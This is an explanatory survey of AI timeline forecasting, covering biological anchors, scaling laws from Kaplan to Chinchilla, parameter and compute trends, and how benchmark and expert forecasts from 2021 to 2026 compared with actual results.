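The lifetime anchor allows a rough test of whether brain-sized computing is enough. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds. In that time, a brain would perform 10^23 operations at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 per second, or 10^25 at Kurzweil's 10^16. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^24.

AI developers reached these totals several years ago. OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 to train PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022. Neither was a human-level AI, so matching the computing a brain does while growing up isn't enough to produce one.

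Cotra expected this, so it doesn't refute her. Epoch AI explains that she adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards to 10^28, about 4,000 times PaLM's total, partly because human engineering usually starts out much less efficient than nature. A low anchor would also have given systems like AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, a substantial chance of being transformative, which they weren't. But because the adjustment is several powers of ten, only part of the estimate comes from biology, and the rest is a judgement about how well machines learn.

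### Yudkowsky's critique and the error in the model

In 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought we could learn little from the anchors because brains and computers use their computing power so differently. He also expected someone to discover a new approach to AI before the 2050s, which would make the computing power needed to train AI with 2020 methods irrelevant.

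Cotra's defenders replied that the anchors can still serve as a rough upper bound, because training one giant model is a brute-force way to build AI and a better method should only bring the date forward. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy adds on his blog, Cold Takes, that some of the report's conclusions depend on few of its estimates, such as the claim that even the most demanding anchors may become affordable this century. The bound could still be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution also needed an environment, and simulating a rich enough one might take far more computation than running the nervous systems in it.

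The model's largest known error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later data and finds that she was close on both spending and the price of computing. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the lower rate produces a 14-fold gain and the higher rate a gain of nearly 60,000-fold. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more room for improvement remained. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

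A simple calculation reproduces the effect on the date. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between GPT-3 and a plausible threshold at about twelve powers of ten. If effective compute (computing multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly what Cotra expected, the gap closes in about 22 years, or by 2042. At the later estimate of 10.7-fold a year, it closes in about 12 years, or by 2032. The anchors mattered much less, since removing all of them except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the result.

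By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The reasons given in Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, include surprisingly fast progress, a less demanding definition of "transformative", and the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough.

Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra's model forecast, but notes that the new approach he predicted hasn't appeared and that scaling up existing methods has mostly worked. It also reports that a successor to Cotra's model, built by Tom Davidson in 2023, gives 2030 when run with the later data. It calls it impressive that correcting one or two inputs produces a date so close to current opinion. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because current opinion comes partly from the same trends and nobody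 can yet check the date against events.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for the Singularity in economic statistics instead of comparing computers with brains. He examined whether cheap computing could push growth ever higher. The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially human labour. If computers replace workers easily, businesses will use more and more computers, and the economy will increasingly grow at the pace of computing. If an essential step in production still needs people, that step will limit output, and cheaper computers will add less and less.

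The two cases should look different in the data well before output explodes. In an economy heading for a singularity, productivity growth should speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on the goods that computing makes cheaper. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing and concluded that the Singularity was not near.

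Kurzweil's supporters could reply that an accelerating curve looks unremarkable until late. Nordhaus's tests partly address this objection, because shares of income and spending should begin to move before total output does. A stronger reply is that Nordhaus's data predate large language models, which can do many office tasks that earlier software couldn't. The tests would have to be rerun on recent data to show whether computers have become better substitutes for workers.

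### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them from true to false on a five-point scale. Each volunteer graded the statements in random order, and a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia also graded them, using a less careful method.

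Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

| Grade | 2009, nine volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

Kurzweil has graded himself far more generously, at 102 correct out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes his predictions as hard to score, and vague wording may explain part of the gap. The score also depends on how Armstrong divided up the text. A commenter noted that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, while local roads would stay conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, one false and one true, though the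 true one took little foresight.

There is no good baseline for judging percentages like these. Armstrong thinks that even 30% is much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But the predictions aren't independent, since one mistaken belief about a technology can make several of them fail. Virtual reality accounted for many of the failures in the 2019 set. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images, and a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch. He did better on privacy, predicting near-unbreakable encryption alongside databases that record people's every move.

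Some of his misses were about how people would choose to use technology they already had. The volunteers marked him wrong for predicting that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. The pandemic made both predictions come true a year later.

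## Model size: parameter counts from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and after

Kurzweil, Moravec and Cotra compared the brain with computing power. Around 2020, the public began to notice a simpler measure, the number of parameters in a model, which are the values adjusted during training. OpenAI's language models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in two years. Other developers then passed 500 billion, and on a graph the models seemed to be approaching the size of the human brain.

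| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 117 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (estimate) |

The last figure comes from Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI kept secret.

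Developers choose a model's size before they train it. These models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers, and the parameter count depends on the number of layers and their width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation 12 × layers × width². GPT-2 had 48 layers with a width of 1,600, which comes to about 1.5 billion parameters. A company can build a model as large as its computers can hold, so a high count doesn't show that the model was trained well.

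### The comparison with synapses

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a rumour circulated that it would have 100 trillion parameters, which is also a commonly quoted number for the synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain. It is easy to equate parameters with synapses because many parameters set the strength of a connection between two units in an artificial network. When Moonshot AI released its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in July 2026, a company official likened parameters to the brain's neural connections, according to People's Daily's *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026).

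If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, matching that number takes about nine doublings from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Parameter counts doubled every 2.3 months between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and at that pace a model would have reached 100 trillion in early 2022. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they doubled about every ten months. Extending the slower pace from GPT-4 gives late 2027, or 2030 if the brain has ten times as many synapses.

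This calculation doesn't show that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse. A parameter is one stored number, while a synapse is a junction between cells that changes with its chemistry and recent activity. Even among artificial networks, parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, nearly as many as Erdil's figure for GPT-4, but it was far less capable.

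### Why developers expected size to matter

Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, provided better evidence for building large models than the synapse comparison. They measured how a language model's prediction error changes as the model grows. A language model processes text as tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next.

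For models with N parameters and plenty of training text, they found:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so each doubling cuts it by about 5%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The improvement was slow but very regular, and it showed no sign of flattening up to the largest model in the study, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

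Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If compute is fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers acted accordingly, and GPT-3 and Gopher each learned from about 300 billion tokens even though Gopher was 60% larger.

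Supporters of the "scaling hypothesis" held that familiar kinds of neural network would become generally intelligent if developers made them large enough and trained them on enough data. GPT-3 gave them some encouragement. It could write passable program code and rudimentary music although nobody had designed it to, according to Lohn and Musser (2022) in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

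The scaling law itself gave no support to forecasts based on 100 trillion parameters. Kaplan and his co-authors knew that the loss had to level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that their equations contradict each other at large scales. The recommended amount of data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss that much data allows. The contradiction appears at about one trillion parameters, a hundredth of the rumoured size of GPT-4, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected their law to fail at or before that point.

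### Why a smaller model beat Gopher

In 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

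If a developer enlarges the model and keeps the data the same, only the size term shrinks, and the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β. On a fixed budget, a larger model also has to learn from fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Since α and β are similar, the exponent is close to one half. Hoffmann and his co-authors estimated it in three ways and got 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the dataset about three times as large.

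To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. It also outperformed the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

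Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so size and data weren't the only differences. But the team also ran a smaller, better controlled experiment with a compute budget of 10^21 FLOP. They trained one model at roughly the size the older law recommended, 4.7 billion parameters, and another at their own recommended size, 2.8 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

The two studies disagreed partly because their methods differed. Developers normally adjust a model by smaller and smaller amounts during training. Kaplan and his co-authors reduced the adjustments on the same schedule in every run, whatever the amount of data, which Hoffmann and colleagues think distorted the comparison between size and data. Many of the models in the earlier study also had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how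 the two teams counted parameters. The earlier study left out those that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model, while the DeepMind study included them.

Chinchilla greatly raised estimates of the compute needed to train very large models well. DeepMind estimated that compute-optimal training of a one-trillion-parameter model would take 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times Gopher's compute, while a ten-trillion-parameter model would need about 22,500 times Gopher's compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need two quadrillion tokens and about 10^30 FLOP.

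### The corrected fit

DeepMind's formula contained a mistake. Its published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the team's other two methods gave about 20, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla itself at about that ratio. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a graph in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour, which gave them 240 usable points.

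| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Corrected, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The new constants fit the data better and give about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as the original team confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The early stop also made the error margins too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that narrow would have required 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

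The corrected formula shows that increasing model size without adding data would have achieved little. The table gives the formula's results for Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters trained on Gopher's dataset.

| Model | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
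| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary, 100 trillion | 300 billion | 0.007 | 0.132 | 1.956 |

The imaginary model would take about 300 times Chinchilla's compute for an improvement of less than 1%. The actual improvement would probably be even smaller, because the formula comes from models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the few models with very little data for their size did much worse than it predicts.

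Chinchilla's main advice, that model size and training data should grow together, has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the analysis in several ways and still supported it. The exact formula is less settled. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. Researchers have kept proposing new versions, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026), which had lower errors than Chinchilla's formula in most of that paper's own tests.

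### Model sizes after GPT-4

By the end of 2024 the leading models were probably much smaller than GPT-4. Erdil, then at Epoch AI, inferred their sizes from speed and price, because a larger model needs more computation per token. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran at least twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the model between them. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, within perhaps a factor of two, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to ten trillion parameters.

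Chinchilla explains only part of the reversal. After ChatGPT became popular, companies spent much more on running their models. Small models are cheaper to run, so it made sense to train models even smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and to use more data. Developers also learned distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's output. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes cheap tokens more valuable. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

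Sam Altman of OpenAI had anticipated the change. The Decoder reports that soon after GPT-4's release, he compared the race for more parameters to chip makers' earlier race for higher clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

Sizes then rose again, but the meaning of the count had changed because many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which the network contains many separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, while the number used for a given token, called the active parameters, determines most of the computing. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026) gives the figures for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, and DonanımHaber's *Mistral Large 4 tanıtıldı* gives them for the French company Mistral's.

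| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a third as many active ones. Anyone plotting both models on one line has to choose between these counts, and neither continues the earlier series.

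The largest models in 2026 have trillions of parameters in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. According to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), xAI finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter Grok model in June, about three times the size of the one it was then using. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans a model with eight trillion parameters and that Alibaba is aiming for five to ten trillion. It also cites an industry estimate, first reported by the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 has about eight trillion. Anthropic doesn't publish the number. If the estimate is right, Mythos 5 is between four and five times the size of GPT-4. If parameter counts had kept growing at the pace set between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest model would have had about 35 trillion by September 2026.

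TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (August 2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 would have ten trillion parameters. The article is weak evidence for that figure because it also misattributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

A model with 100 trillion parameters may be possible but not worth running. In 2024 Erdil estimated that existing hardware could run one for about $3,000 per million output tokens, which he thought was getting close to the cost of hiring a person. He guessed that models with one to ten trillion parameters would do better by using more computation for each answer.

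### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

A second popular trend was in training compute rather than model size. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold each year. It rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Before 2012 the doubling time had been about two years.

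OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet took about 0.0058 of them, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. From its publication in October 2017 to July 2025 is 93 months:

- 93 / 3.4 = 27.4 doublings, a rise of about 170 million-fold
- 1.5 × 10^23 × 1.7 × 10^8 = about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

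The largest published estimate for any training run by then was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than the trend line's value. The trend line had passed 5 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2021. Since AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every eight months.

The size of the error depends on where the trend line starts. Lohn and Musser drew the same 3.4-month doubling trend through a much lower point, 20,000 petaflop/s-days at GPT-3's release in 2020. Extending their version to July 2025 gives about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still nearly 900 times too high. Growth had already fallen behind both versions by 2020, when GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero nearly three years earlier.

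OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long growth would continue, though it thought several more years were possible. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

Lohn and Musser estimated training costs by multiplying the compute on the trend line by the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. If that price stayed the same, the cost of a single training run would match that of several famous projects, one soon after another.

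| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Finding the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would have extended the trend only slightly. If prices halved every four years, a training run would cost more than US GDP in November 2026 rather than June. If they halved every two years, that date would move to May 2027. With a 3.4-month doubling time, even a tenfold fall in prices would add less than a year of growth. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

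They were right about the 3.4-month doubling, but training compute kept growing after that trend ended. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did.

*On AI and Compute* describes a milestone Carey proposed for this trend, a training run that uses as much computing as a human brain does in 18 years. At Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second, that is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The original GPT-4 passed it, since Epoch AI counts it among the models that took more than 10^25 FLOP. Like PaLM before it, GPT-4 matched a growing brain's computing but was not a human-level AI.

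### Why lower prediction error doesn't give a date

Both trends broke, but models still predict text better when developers increase size and data together, which was the central finding behind those trends. The loss therefore seems a better basis for a forecast than parameters or compute alone, because it measures how well a model predicts text.

A forecaster would have to decide which loss counts as human level, because none of the scaling laws includes that number. Kaplan and his co-authors left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and they warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Based on model size and amount of training data, the corrected formula predicts almost the same loss for GPT-3 (2.009) and Gopher (2.000), yet GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. The formula isn't strictly valid for GPT-3, which was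 trained on a different collection of text, but a forecast covering many companies' models would have the same problem.

Small errors in the chosen loss would also change the forecast date substantially. Under the corrected formula, aiming for a loss of 1.88 instead of 1.90 takes nearly five times as much compute. A target of 1.75 would take a lot of compute with DeepMind's original constants, but it is impossible with the corrected ones, which give a minimum loss of 1.82.

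## Benchmarks that fell sooner than forecasters expected, 2021 to 2026

Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Unlike prediction error, they let a forecaster compare those systems with skilled humans, because people can take the same tests. Benchmarks also supply much of the evidence for the argument that AI progress outpaces expectations. Since 2021 several groups have asked forecasters to predict scores in advance, and AI systems have mostly beaten the forecasts, sometimes by years. But a forecaster can misjudge a test without misjudging how far AI still has to go, so these results don't show that transformative AI will also arrive years sooner than expected.

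### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised an early AI forecasting contest. In August 2021, his group asked professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score of any AI system on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of mathematics competition problems that the group had released. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

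| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters didn't expect 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. By coincidence, Google published a MATH score of 50.3%, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due, which made the miss look worse.

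The contest's design explains some of the error. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without this limit, his range for MMLU would have had a 40% chance of including the result. He thought his MATH forecast would have missed anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast. The group faced no such limit, but gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

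Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) found that both results fell well inside his range, though he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again put almost no probability on the MMLU score models reached. Two questions are thin evidence, but the results suggest that people who had just seen a large error could correct for it.

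### The 2022 tournament and the later expert panel

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

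| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These probabilities can't be multiplied to get odds of one in many thousands, because better language models raised all four scores. Anyone who underestimated language models was likely to miss all four. Steinhardt noticed that in their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't heard about Minerva.

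The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and their pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. This supports trend extrapolation over a few years. The institute attributes part of the program's success to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that didn't happen, which a simple rule can easily get right.

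Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

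The apparent four or five years of progress in a few weeks came from a test with only 15 programming problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still too low, but the surprise amounts to a handful of problems.

The panel made a similar error about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, the best system's horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through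 2026* recounts an individual forecaster's January prediction about time horizons that already looked too cautious by early March.

### From test problems to unsolved ones

Mathematics produced the largest surprises. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, some at research level. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks the forecasts he made as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. The best score actually reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

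Todd had thought that AI might be much worse at unsolved problems than at FrontierMath problems, which have known answers. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize Problem.) Over a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for such a result. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

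In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the motion of fluids. Todd thinks it is probably right but says formal validation could take years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude model. According to Inc. Russia, the original version ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT had successfully completed a series of technical checks by 27 November. The Clay institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. If either proof stands, the median forecast in the 2024 survey was almost thirty years too late.

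### Forecasts that came late or failed

AI forecasts can also overestimate progress, including those from people who build or sell AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September, its publisher, AI Forecast Ledger, had marked only one of five settled predictions correct, a prediction of Olympiad gold. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. All three predictions missed. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general success rate.

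The ledger's other miss was the prediction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, puts AI's share of the company's approved code at over 80% in May 2026. That figure covers only one company, so the prediction failed as stated, but it was much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd's suggested rule of thumb is to expect it in six to eighteen. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, likewise found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction.

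Older forecasts were far worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

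Economic forecasts have had mixed results. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. But AI companies have grown faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists also expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. AI revenue can grow rapidly for some time while the economy stays mostly the same, because even $100 billion is small compared with world output.

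### What researchers expect, and how they define it

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

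Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, covers the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers had answered it in December 2024, before many of the results described above. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people, about 10% replied, and it analyzed 1,580 responses. Employees of leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

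The table compares the LEAP panel's forecast with two other research surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes one from 2012 and 2013, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes another from 2019.

| Year asked | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
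| 2019 | Machines able to do every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Better and cheaper at every task | 2059 |
| 2023 | Better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| 2024 | Better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| 2026 | AGI, as the LEAP panel defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier since 2022, but the wording of the question affects them much more. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be better at every task by 2042 but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. These dates ought to be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 56-year gap is three times as large as the shift in the task date since 2016. The gap, which AI Impacts can't fully explain, suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

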